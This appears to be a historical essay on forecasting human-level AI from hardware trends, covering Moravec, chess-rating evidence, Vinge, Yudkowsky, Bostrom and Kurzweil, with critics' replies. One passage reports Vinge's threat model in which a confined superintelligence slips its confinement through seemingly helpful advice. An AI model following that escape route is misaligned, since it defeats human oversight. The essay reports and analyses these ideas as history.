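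By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer delivered 1 MIPS, and there was no reason to buy anything cheaper. The speed of AI researchers' machines then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. During those years programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 the theorem-proving program EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

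The chart extends Moravec's 1984 defence and has the same limit, because slow progress at constant speed doesn't show whether speed is important. Outside a few exceptional fields, his positive evidence came from less than a decade, when learning methods were spreading at the same time as faster machines. The figures are also imprecise, since Moravec writes in the passage on reading programs that widely available computers had already reached 10 MIPS by the end of the 1980s.

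Hanson asked which researchers' computers mattered. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed up AI by firing nearly everyone and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depended on the fastest machine anyone in AI had, Moravec needed to show that its speed had also stayed flat. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

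During a sabbatical in 1992, Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. Communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. He said that AI laboratories had hardly used their Connection Machines, and that all the money ever spent on AI computers would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

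Moravec addressed the firing question by extending the earlier toy example, in which 1,000 researchers reach full AI in year 20. If funders dismiss half the researchers and double the computer power of the rest, AI arrives in year 19. It arrives in year 17 if one researcher in eight remains, and in year 14 if ten remain and work on supercomputers. Moravec did not believe ten people could make the necessary discoveries in time, because AI needed a lot of trial and error and some luck.

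Hanson replied that the model then had to include how many trials AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. He noted that without some limit on how well large teams work, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap. Few people would accept that plan. Once researchers' work counts as a second input, a curve of computer power is not enough to predict when AI will arrive, and Moravec had no figures for how researchers and computers combine.

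### What chess measured

From 1960 on, IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored chess programs for the publicity and gave them time on their best machines, some of which were being tested before delivery to nuclear weapons laboratories. Chess hardware therefore became enormously faster, while the hardware used in most AI research did not. Chess also had a reliable measure of skill. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's explained that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, and later McCarthy, called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly used in genetics, because every tournament player has a numerical rating and a machine can earn one too.

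The Elo rating system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player is *d* points ahead, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))**

In chess ratings, a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) gives ratings of about 1,500 for an average club player and more than 2,000 for players of national level. In Moravec's chart, the ratings of chess programs rise from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences a machine could examine grew ten-millionfold. If speed alone explained the rise, each tenfold increase would have added about 270 points, but Moravec also credited a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better ways of scoring positions.

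An experimenter can isolate the effect of speed by having a program play a slower copy of itself. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs did this in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. In each 20-game match, one copy searched one ply (a move by one player) deeper than the other. The extra ply added an average of 246 rating points for searches of 3 to 8 plies. Thompson and Joe Condon ran a second experiment the next year with searches of 4 to 9 plies and found a gain of 217 points, according to *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000).

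A rule of thumb from Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chip designer, converts these results into computer speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) wrote that searching four more plies multiplies the number of positions by about a thousand. One ply then multiplies it by about 5.6, or two and a half doublings, so Belle gained roughly 90 to 100 points each time its speed doubled. Researchers therefore had a figure for how much extra computing improved performance on this one task years before Moravec published *Mind Children*.

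The figure was less exact than it looked. Heinz calculated that self-play experiments need at least 1,000 games per match to settle whether the gains shrink at greater depth. By Heinz's formula, a program that scores 15 out of 20 could be about 40 to 480 points stronger than its opponent, at 95% confidence. Heinz then ran 17,150 games with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The copy that searched deeper won a smaller share of games as depth increased, and more games ended in draws. This was the first statistically firm evidence that deeper search brings diminishing returns.

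Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used the results of actual competitions. (This is Neil Thompson of MIT, not the builder of Belle.) They collected ratings and computing power for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ten times the computing power went with 242 more rating points. The results are easier to compare per doubling:

| Evidence | Rating points per doubling of speed |
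|---|---|
| Belle against itself, 1982 and 1983 | About 90 to 100 |
| Zugzwang, a parallel program, against itself, 1994 | 109 |
| The Deep Blue team's planning figure | About 60 |
| Competition programs, 1957 to 2019 | About 73 |
| Common estimate around 2004 | 50 |
| Common estimate in 2014 | About 30 |

The last two rows come from *the new chess world champion* (2014). Some of the spread arises because self-play exaggerates rating differences, and more of it because returns shrink as programs get stronger. The estimates from 1982 to 2019 still agree within a factor of four, far better than estimates of the brain's computing power. In all of them, each doubling of speed adds a certain number of rating points, so exponential growth in hardware produces roughly steady progress in play.

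### Deep Blue as one-thirtieth of a brain

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Moravec estimated that a program on an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions for each position. For chess alone, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, roughly 1/30 of his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. He suggested that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, might plausibly apply 1/30 of his brainpower to chess. On that assumption, the near tie supports the brain estimate.

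The argument is weak, mainly because nobody had measured the share of Kasparov's brainpower that he used for chess. Moravec got 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by his brain estimate, and then called the result plausible. His 1988 brain estimate was ten times lower and would have given nearly 1/3, which also sounds plausible. So does 1/1,000, since evolution did not shape the brain for chess. The match could have counted against the estimate only if Deep Blue had needed more computing power than a whole brain.

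The figure of 3 million MIPS is also uncertain. Hsu allowed up to 40,000 instructions for each position, which puts Deep Blue at up to 8 million MIPS. In slides for Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, the team rated a single chess chip at 25 to 100 billion instructions a second. At that rating, Deep Blue's 480 chips, running at a fifth of their peak speed, deliver 2.4 to 9.6 million MIPS, or 1/42 to 1/10 of the brain estimate.

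Better software changes the fraction far more. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a much later program, played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and older programs. It estimates that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop computer introduced in 1994 and some 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. By the logic of the 1/30 argument, Kasparov would then be using about one part in 1.5 million of his brain. The 1/30 figure therefore reflected how efficient the best chess program was in 1997.

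Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect sympathetic to Moravec's view, thought Deep Blue justified even more optimism. He guessed in the commentary that reprogrammable chips costing $20 each could do the work of Deep Blue's special ones. He thought anyone could add Deep Blue's power to a desktop machine for less than $6,000 and use it for other tasks. If so, the hardware for human-level AI was already on sale, and the rest was "merely" programming. Moravec replied that special hardware tends to keep its advantage only briefly. But anyone who accepted both the charts and Clemmensen's guess had to conclude that the missing part was software, as McCarthy had said all along.

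### Hardware gains and software gains

In the data of Thompson and colleagues, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess ratings. This does not mean that hardware produced 88% of the progress, because software improved as computers got faster. Comparing ratings with speed alone therefore counts much of what programmers achieved as a gain from hardware. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on tests by engineers in each field, which showed that more computation improves results. Those tests do not measure how much of the historical gain came from faster computers.

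*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) better separates the effects of hardware and software by comparing the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. Over that period, a good desktop processor became eight times faster at running Stockfish, but the old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one. Running the old version eight times faster gained 189 rating points. The full gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list, or 631 in Stockfish's own self-play tests. Hardware therefore accounted for 30 to 50% of the progress and software for the rest, at least in the experiment's very fast games.

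Software also played a large role in Deep Blue's history. In 1996 an earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, the team put as much chess knowledge as it could onto a redesigned chip and made speed the second priority. More work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

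This evidence favours McCarthy's view that old computers lacked only the right programs. A desktop machine of 1994 could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did, if someone had known how to program it. But Moravec's old reply, that slow machines keep researchers from finding good methods, still counts against that view. Stockfish's developers test new versions against old ones, and Heinz's calculations suggest that detecting a small improvement takes many games. Stockfish would have run well enough on the computers of 1994, but its developers could have tested only a small fraction of the changes that made it good.

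### Why one game was not enough

The link between computation and ability had been measured in chess, but this didn't make the larger forecast convincing, partly because programmers knew in advance how to turn speed into better chess. A faster machine could look further ahead, which usually led to better moves. Nobody had a comparable procedure for understanding a story or running a household, so running a program for those tasks on a faster computer would mostly have produced the same mistakes in less time.

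Even Go, another board game, turned out very differently from chess. Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took less than twenty. In the data of Thompson and colleagues, ten times the computing power goes with 246 more rating points in Go, almost the same as in chess. But computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation in Go, and a new search method in 2006 brought a marked jump in strength. When AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Better chips supplied a factor of about 100, and the rest came from using 75 times as many processors.

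Someone who knew the chess results perfectly in 1997 could not have worked out that factor of 7,500. The gain per doubling may carry over from one game to another, but the starting point does not, and predicting a date requires both. Thompson and colleagues also had to measure each of their other fields separately, and the results share no common scale. For weather forecasts, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with an error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller. In oil exploration, which Moravec had guessed was another exception to the freeze, the drilling success rate of one company, BP, rose by 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, after an adjustment for wells getting harder to find.

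Moravec still expected the pattern to spread to other abilities. He compared human abilities to a landscape and computer power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills that the flood had just reached. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social skill were mountain peaks, which he expected it to cover within another half century. The order is plausible, but the heights are guesses. To make a forecast from them, Moravec needed to know how much computing power each ability required, and he had only his estimate for the brain to go on.

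Hanson had objected to this step, arguing that the successes came from fields that researchers already thought were short of processor speed. He now asked Moravec about the other fields. Moravec had said that human intuition also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge, and Hanson asked whether faster computers would speed up acquiring it. Moravec did not answer directly. He hoped that a commercial robot industry, eventually larger than the whole information industry of the time, would pay for the experiments and data gathering.

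Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, was surprised that the paper emphasised speed so heavily. The fifth-generation project, a large Japanese AI programme, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, but it had achieved little. Duch considered both speed and the right structure necessary. In his view, chess needed only a fairly simple structure, a search through possible moves, while Go needed a more complex one and everyday thinking needed one more complex still.

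Moravec answered that a human brain is only about a thousand times larger than a mouse's, and a mouse cannot achieve human intelligence. He estimated that computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is good evidence that a machine can be too small to think like a human, which Duch had already granted. Moravec argued from evolution that the right structure would follow. Natural selection had reached human intelligence through small steps that were each useful, so engineers could do the same and sometimes look at the biological answers. He expected robots to perceive and move about as well as lizards by 2010.

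### The comparison with atomic physics

The published comments are about whether Moravec was right and how soon the machines would come, with hardly anything about harm. David Villa came closest when he asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI. If that sum brought human-level intelligence within reach, he wrote, $30 or $40 million might go beyond it, and the process could then reinforce itself until it produced cheap and very powerful "super-minds". Later writers on AI risk feared much the same sequence, but Villa offered it as a reason to invest. In 1999 a reader asked how to board one of the arks that Moravec had suggested people build before the flood reached the peaks.

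Moravec told Villa that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody saw enough need to pay it. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball interest with little money. He wrote that only the atomic bomb had made atomic physics interesting in "the halls of power", and that in 1998 no one outside "a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" expected anything comparable from AI. He was content to work patiently towards AI around 2020 instead of campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner.

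That is a fair account of how little the charts had achieved by then, and it implies that no chart could do much better until people had seen what a machine could do. But the history of the bomb is less discouraging than Moravec suggested. The United States government funded the bomb before one existed, because physicists had measured fission in the laboratory and could calculate the energy a chain reaction would release. Outside chess, AI researchers in 1998 had no comparable calculation.

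## Hardware curves become forecasts of a singularity, 1993 to 2005

Moravec used the growth of computer power to predict when machines would match humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge used the same growth to predict that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center.

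Vinge called this event the singularity, a point where existing models of the world stop working and a new reality takes over. He argued that once machines smarter than people drive progress, it will speed up and include the creation of still smarter machines. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same process in 1965 and named it an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a smarter-than-human machine in the twentieth century. Vinge tied the date to a trend in computer hardware.

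### Vinge's dates and the 1992 workshop

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become intelligent themselves, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware. Citing Moravec's *Mind Children*, he called hardware progress "amazingly steady" and based his forecast largely on that trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named the years because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

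Vinge expected the software to be ready later than the hardware, unlike Moravec in the 1970s. He thought developing it would take many false starts, so self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The hardware curve therefore gave him an earliest date, but he offered no separate argument for 2030 as the latest.

The essay also describes how experts of the time saw the hardware gap. In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, the maker of the Connection Machine, held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". Vinge's source was a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, so his account is second-hand. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist outside biology and that algorithms were of central importance. They disagreed about how much raw computing power a brain has. If computer power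 doubles every 18 months, the date formula turns their positions into these figures:

| Group at the workshop | Shortfall of the largest 1992 computers | Hardware matches the brain |
|---|---|---|
| A minority | At most a thousandfold | By about 2007 |
| The majority, agreeing with Moravec | Between a hundredfold and a hundred-millionfold | In 10 to 40 years, or 2002 to 2032 |
| Another minority | As much as ten-billionfold | As late as about 2042 |

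(Vinge reported the majority's view in years and the two minorities' views as factors. The rest is arithmetic.)

The majority agreed only loosely, since a range of 10 to 40 years allows for a millionfold disagreement about the size of the gap. The range also fits badly with Vinge's own forecast. If brain-level hardware might not arrive until 2032, and software would come later still, he had no good reason to say that a singularity after 2030 would surprise him.

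The most pessimistic group pointed to research suggesting that a single neuron might compute far more than most people believed. By the formula, this would delay the singularity by only a few decades, but Vinge thought it might never come. He assumed that engineers would need increasingly capable machines to handle the growing complexity of chip design. If computers stayed far below human ability, engineers would not get that help, and the hardware curve would begin to flatten in the early 2000s. His argument made hardware progress and machine ability depend on each other, while in most hardware-extrapolation charts only ability depends on hardware. Neither Vinge nor the workshop had a measure of machine ability.

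### Vinge on extinction

Vinge was much more worried than Moravec. He wrote that the time after the singularity could be "pretty bad" and that the physical extinction of the human race was one possibility. He thought others might be worse, and pointed to how humans treat animals.

In discussing the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, Vinge considered two kinds of protection, which were confining the machine and using only its advice, or building rules into it. Against confinement, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely find some helpful advice that would incidentally lead to freedom. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He also thought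 competition would prevent governments from stopping the technology, even if they were in "deadly fear" of it, because a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Later writers on AI risk would make much the same points. None of these points depends on the hardware trend, and someone who expected superhuman machines in the year 2500 could accept them all. The trend made the danger urgent only for readers who believed that computing power would turn into intelligence. Vinge admitted that he had "only analogies" for what would happen after the singularity.

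He did list signs to watch for as the singularity approached. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of job, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. Job automation was the closest thing in the essay to a measure of machine ability, but he gave no figures for its extent or speed.

### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", Yudkowsky turned the hardware trend into a feedback loop. He supposed that human researchers double computer speed every two years, and that computers with human-level intelligence then take over the research. Each doubling still takes them two years of their own working time, but they work twice as fast after each one. The doublings therefore take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on. Together they take four years, after which computing speed is, in theory, infinite.

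To put a date on this, Yudkowsky extrapolated ordinary hardware trends to the year in which computers would match the brain. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) quoted a version that put the year around 2035. In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Papworth (2005) reproduced a later version that put it at 2021. Papworth, who blogged about online communities, enjoyed the passage but compared it with a joke forecast that Elvis impersonators would soon be a third of the world's population.

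Hanson had objected as soon as the idea appeared on a mailing list. "Computer power does not equal smartness", Hanson (1996) wrote, and asked for an argument that speed would keep doubling every two subjective years. Two years later he tested the idea against history. He argued that if the rate of improvement depended on how much thinking went into computer research, the doubling time should have fallen in proportion as the number of researchers grew, and he believed it had not. He also doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would make hardware improve twice as fast.

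Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day, under the same title, that the passage was only an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that nobody could justify an endless series of 18-month doublings, but he thought the real process would be more extreme, because machines would improve in the quality of their thinking as well as in speed. The essay defined this quality, which he called smartness, by what a mind finds obvious and what it can invent or comprehend. Nobody could have measured smartness in a computer of 1996 and plotted it.

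Yudkowsky based his claim that the software was within reach on confidence in his own ability. He wrote that, given brain-level computing power and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He meant this as a goal rather than a warning. When he announced the essay in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he gave its interim meaning of life as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

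### Bostrom on software and survival

Bostrom used Moravec's brain estimate as a lower bound, but much of his 1998 paper is about software. He proposed copying the brain's learning rules, giving the machine a suitable initial structure, connecting it to cameras and microphones, and letting it learn as a child does, instead of programming in an adult's knowledge.

The main uncertainty was how much of the brain's structure is inborn. If every mental function depended on its own complicated circuit, shaped over millions of years, copying the brain would be extremely hard. Bostrom argued that the cortex is more flexible. In one experiment, researchers rerouted visual nerve fibres into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, and that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that researchers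 might need to discover only a few learning rules and a fairly simple starting structure.

This evidence about how brains develop makes the approach plausible, but it doesn't show how long the work will take. Bostrom called his own figure of fifteen years "a wild guess". *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, another of his essays, also grants that the time needed for software is harder to analyse rigorously than the time for hardware. He was wrong about one important detail, since he thought that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, worked for up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. Researchers in the 2010s used it to train vastly larger networks.

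Bostrom wrote that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the supremacy "and even to the survival" of the human species. He said it was contentious whether anyone could design its motives to guarantee that it never harmed people. He expected people to build it either way, because every step towards it would be profitable and there was no natural place to stop. These points take up two paragraphs near the end of a paper that is mostly about when superintelligence might arrive.

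In later postscripts, Bostrom compared his forecast with events. In October 2005 the fastest supercomputer, IBM's Blue Gene/L, reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, more than Moravec's estimate for the whole brain and within the period Bostrom had forecast. By then, a separate estimate based on the early stages of hearing instead of the retina had also given about 10¹⁴. Yet Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This did not refute his forecast, because he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines and had guessed that the neuroscience would be ready around 2012. But although the hardware forecast had come true, it was no easier to tell how far away the software was. In 2008 he clarified that he had meant to present only the case for superintelligence by 2033, which he gave a probability of less than 50%.

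### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil made the fullest attempt to explain why the hardware trend should continue. He developed the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a 2001 essay and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The 2005 book put the singularity at around 2045, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's review, *The Singularity Is Far*.

The data are the 49 machines mentioned earlier. Kurzweil found that the computing speed $1,000 could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Yee, in *progress in computational power*, redrew the chart from the data in the 1999 book and confirmed that a straight line does not fit, even on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil fitted this curve to the twentieth-century data:

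**calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)**

In 1900 the fraction in the formula is raised to the power 0 and equals 1, so the exponent of 10 is 6.00 − 11.00 = −5. In 2000 the fraction is raised to the power 1, so the exponent is 20.40 − 11.00 = 9.4, which means about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000. The first term in the exponent grows by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, every century.

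Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶. To check his date for 2023, raise 3.4 to the power 1.23, which gives 4.505. Six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. The curve therefore gives 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, just above the 2005 brain estimate. Other years follow in the same way:

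| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

The last row is Kurzweil's date for $1,000 of computing to match the whole human race, which he counted as ten billion brains.

Kurzweil's date for matching the human brain depends mainly on the fast growth of the 1990s, and the curve's continued bend adds little. A line that kept the curve's slope in 2000 would reach 10¹⁶ in 2026, only three years after his date, while a straight line through the curve's values for 1900 and 2000 would reach it in 2046. The bend matters much more for later forecasts. At the slope of 2000, a $1,000 computer would match the human race in 2066 instead of 2049.

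Kurzweil also assumed that special circuits could do the kind of calculation neural networks use at least 100 times more cheaply than an ordinary processor, so he counted that kind of calculation in his data from 2000 onwards. He wrote that this factor was worth about six years. Without it, the 2023 forecast moves to about 2029.

Kurzweil was not consistent about when a computer would match the brain. The 1999 book predicted that a $4,000 computer would do so by 2019, according to *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post that quotes the passage. The fitted curve gives 2022 for such a machine. In the Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil wrote that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020. These differences are small, as the date formula implies they should be.

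### Why the curve should bend upward

Kurzweil did not want to rely on a fitted line alone. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* derives the growth from two quantities. *V* is the velocity of computation, measured in calculations per second per unit cost. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumed that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that better computers help people gain knowledge proportionally faster:

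**V = c₁W**

**dW/dt = c₂V**

Here *c₁* and *c₂* are constants, and *dW/dt* is the rate at which knowledge grows. Putting the first equation into the second gives

**dW/dt = c₁c₂W**

Knowledge then grows in proportion to how much of it there already is, which is the definition of exponential growth. The solution is

**W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)**

where *W₀* is the knowledge at the start. Since *V* is proportional to *W*, computing power grows exponentially too, with a constant doubling time of ln 2 ÷ (*c₁c₂*).

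To get the bend, Kurzweil added *N*, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumed that it also grows exponentially:

**N = c₃e^(c₄t)**

**dW/dt = c₂NV**

Substituting as before gives

**dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W**

The growth rate of knowledge is no longer constant, because it rises with spending. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential inside another exponential:

**W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t))**

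where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, and *W₀* is now a scaling constant.

The model's curve has the same shape as the fitted curve, so the two can be compared. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises in proportion to spending. On the fitted curve, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2% a year. If the model were right, spending on computation would also have grown by only 1.2% a year. Kurzweil put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2% annual growth, it would have been around $280 billion a year in 1900, when the world had mechanical calculators and census tabulators.

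Spending must have grown far faster than that, so the doubling time should have shrunk far more than it did. This is a quantitative version of Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky, and it applies because Kurzweil also assumed that doubling the resources doubles the rate of improvement. The curve may still describe the past well, but its fit doesn't support Kurzweil's explanation of it.

Kurzweil also looked at equations in which knowledge grows in proportion to its own square. These reach infinity on a definite date, as Yudkowsky's loop does. He rejected them because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge arising from finite matter and energy. His singularity is a period of extremely fast growth in which every quantity stays finite.

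The more serious problem with using the model to forecast AI is that none of its variables measures what an AI system can do. *V* is speed for a given price, *W* is knowledge about building computers, *N* is money and *t* is time. All of them could have followed the equations exactly without any computer learning to hold a conversation.

### Software by copying the brain

Kurzweil knew he needed a separate argument for software, which he called even more important than hardware. His main answer was to reverse-engineer the human brain. The 2001 essay first describes destructive scanning, in which researchers would freeze a brain and examine it one very thin slice at a time, recording each neuron, each connection and the chemicals at each junction. Scans of living brains from outside were also improving. Kurzweil thought the most practical method would be to send billions of robots the size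 of blood cells through the brain's capillaries to scan it from inside.

Kurzweil did not think a complete copy of the brain was necessary. Each region contains a lot of repetition, so researchers could work out what the region does and write a more efficient program for it. According to his examples in Scientific American, speech-recognition engineers had copied the brain's first stages of sound processing, Theodore Berger's group at the University of Southern California had built circuits that matched the behaviour of substantial clusters of neurons, and others had simulated the visual areas and the cerebellum. He expected researchers to have detailed maps of the brain's relevant features in the 2020s and to have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029.

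The examples show that copying parts of the brain was possible, but they come from its better understood areas, as Moravec's retina did, and Kurzweil gave no figure for what fraction of the whole they represented. He argued that the rest would follow in time, which was another extrapolation. He noted that critics had once calculated that the human genome project would take thousands of years, yet sequencing sped up so much that it finished on schedule. He expected brain scanning to improve in the same way.

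The comparison works for scanning, where engineers can measure speed and resolution and know when they have finished, but less well for understanding the scans. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* asserts that similar formulas describe the growth of knowledge about human intelligence, but has no data series for that knowledge. Even the scanning timetable was tight. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the tiny robots to be viable by 2030, and in 2008 he thought they were at least a couple of decades away, so his preferred scanning method might not have been ready by the date he gave for the software.

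His brain estimate also assumed that this work would succeed, because nobody can write a program that reproduces what each region does without knowing what that is. Without that knowledge, researchers would need his higher figure of 10¹⁹, which $1,000 buys in about 2031 on the fitted curve. The extra wait is short, but which figure applies depends on progress in neuroscience, which the curve does not measure.

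Kurzweil's other source of software was learning. He expected computers to be reading and understanding documents by themselves in the 2010s. Like Moravec, he noticed that customers could load what a speech recogniser had taken years to learn. Because machines could copy what they learned, he thought any machine that reached human level would quickly surpass it.

He wrote that progress would then "literally get out of our control" and that people would lose the illusion of having a hand on the plug. This did not alarm him, because he expected the new intelligences to seem like "transcendent servants" to people who stayed biological, and to meet all of those people's needs with a trivial part of their own power. His only argument that they would want to do so was that they descended from human civilisation. Vinge had considered extinction when he looked at much the same curve.

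### Vinge's warning about trends

In April 2005, a few months before *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Vinge gave a talk titled *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* at a computing conference. He advised the audience not to believe any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and to prepare for several futures. Three of his four scenarios described ways Moore's law might end. Growth might collapse in a catastrophe, because so much of the economy relied on the same kind of chip. It might level off, leaving programmers to maintain old software forever. Or it might continue long enough to produce the singularity, which he still considered the most likely outcome short of disaster. In the fourth scenario, governments used cheap computing for total surveillance.

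Vinge's list of possible symptoms of levelling off included "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that a software system's maximum effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential growth in hardware power would then produce at most linear improvement in what software does. Vinge presented this as a reason why the singularity might not come, but computer chess had been improving in roughly this way for decades, and a computer had still beaten the world champion.

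## Who rejected the charts, who believed them, and why, 1988 to 2011

When Moravec's and Kurzweil's books reached general readers, most reviewers accepted that computers would keep getting faster but doubted that faster computers would think. Several also questioned the judgement of anyone who predicted that such computers would.

### Is thinking a computation?

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* in the New York Review of Books in February 1990. Moravec expected machines to match humans within forty years. Penrose thought this "might not be an absurdly unreasonable" case for anyone who accepts strong AI, the view that all thinking is computation. But he complained that Moravec treated strong AI as settled, and he set out three possible views:

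| View | Could a computer do what a brain does? | Would it be conscious? | What Penrose expected to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | Computers eventually become our masters |
| The philosopher John Searle's view | Yes | No | Robots without consciousness may take over |
| Penrose's own view | No | No | Computers remain subservient |

Penrose's own view starts from the mathematical fact that some precisely defined problems have no general solution that a computer could find. For example, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever stop running. Penrose suggested that the physics behind consciousness might also be impossible to compute. In that case, a faster computer would come no closer to understanding anything, and marking the brain's level on a chart of computer power would be pointless. He presented this as a possibility and had no experiment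 showing a brain do something no computer could.

On the Usenet group sci.nanotech, Alan Lovejoy asked what would stop engineers from building artificial brains out of whatever natural brains use. The group's moderator answered that Penrose allowed for this, once somebody had discovered the physics. The moderator also liked that Penrose's claim was testable, since anyone who built a truly intelligent computer would refute it. Moravec replied to Penrose in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992) and in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995), a review of Penrose's next book on the subject.

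Penrose also objected to the idea of equivalence. Moravec rated the robots of the time as level with spiders. But a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider does could also do much that no spider can, so it would have to be far superior to a spider before it counted as equal. Penrose did not apply this to humans, but the same reasoning makes Moravec's forecast more worrying, because by the time a machine matched people at everything, it would be well ahead of them at most things.

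Moravec's book alarmed Penrose. Moravec had written cheerfully about computer viruses that might evolve outside human control, and Penrose found it almost inconceivable that anyone could trust such a process. He wrote that if strong AI was right, people would eventually have to face a future like Moravec's, even if it took longer than forty years. Penrose took the danger more seriously than Moravec did, but he believed the computers on the chart could never become intelligent enough to cause it.

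Searle conceded more in his April 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in the New York Review of Books. He assumed for the sake of argument that Kurzweil was right about the growth of computing power and about everything computers would be able to do, but called all of it irrelevant to consciousness. Searle imagined a man who cannot play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him symbols that stand for positions on a chessboard, he looks up what to pass back, and he wins without understanding anything about chess. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program doesn't understand chess either, just as a computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza.

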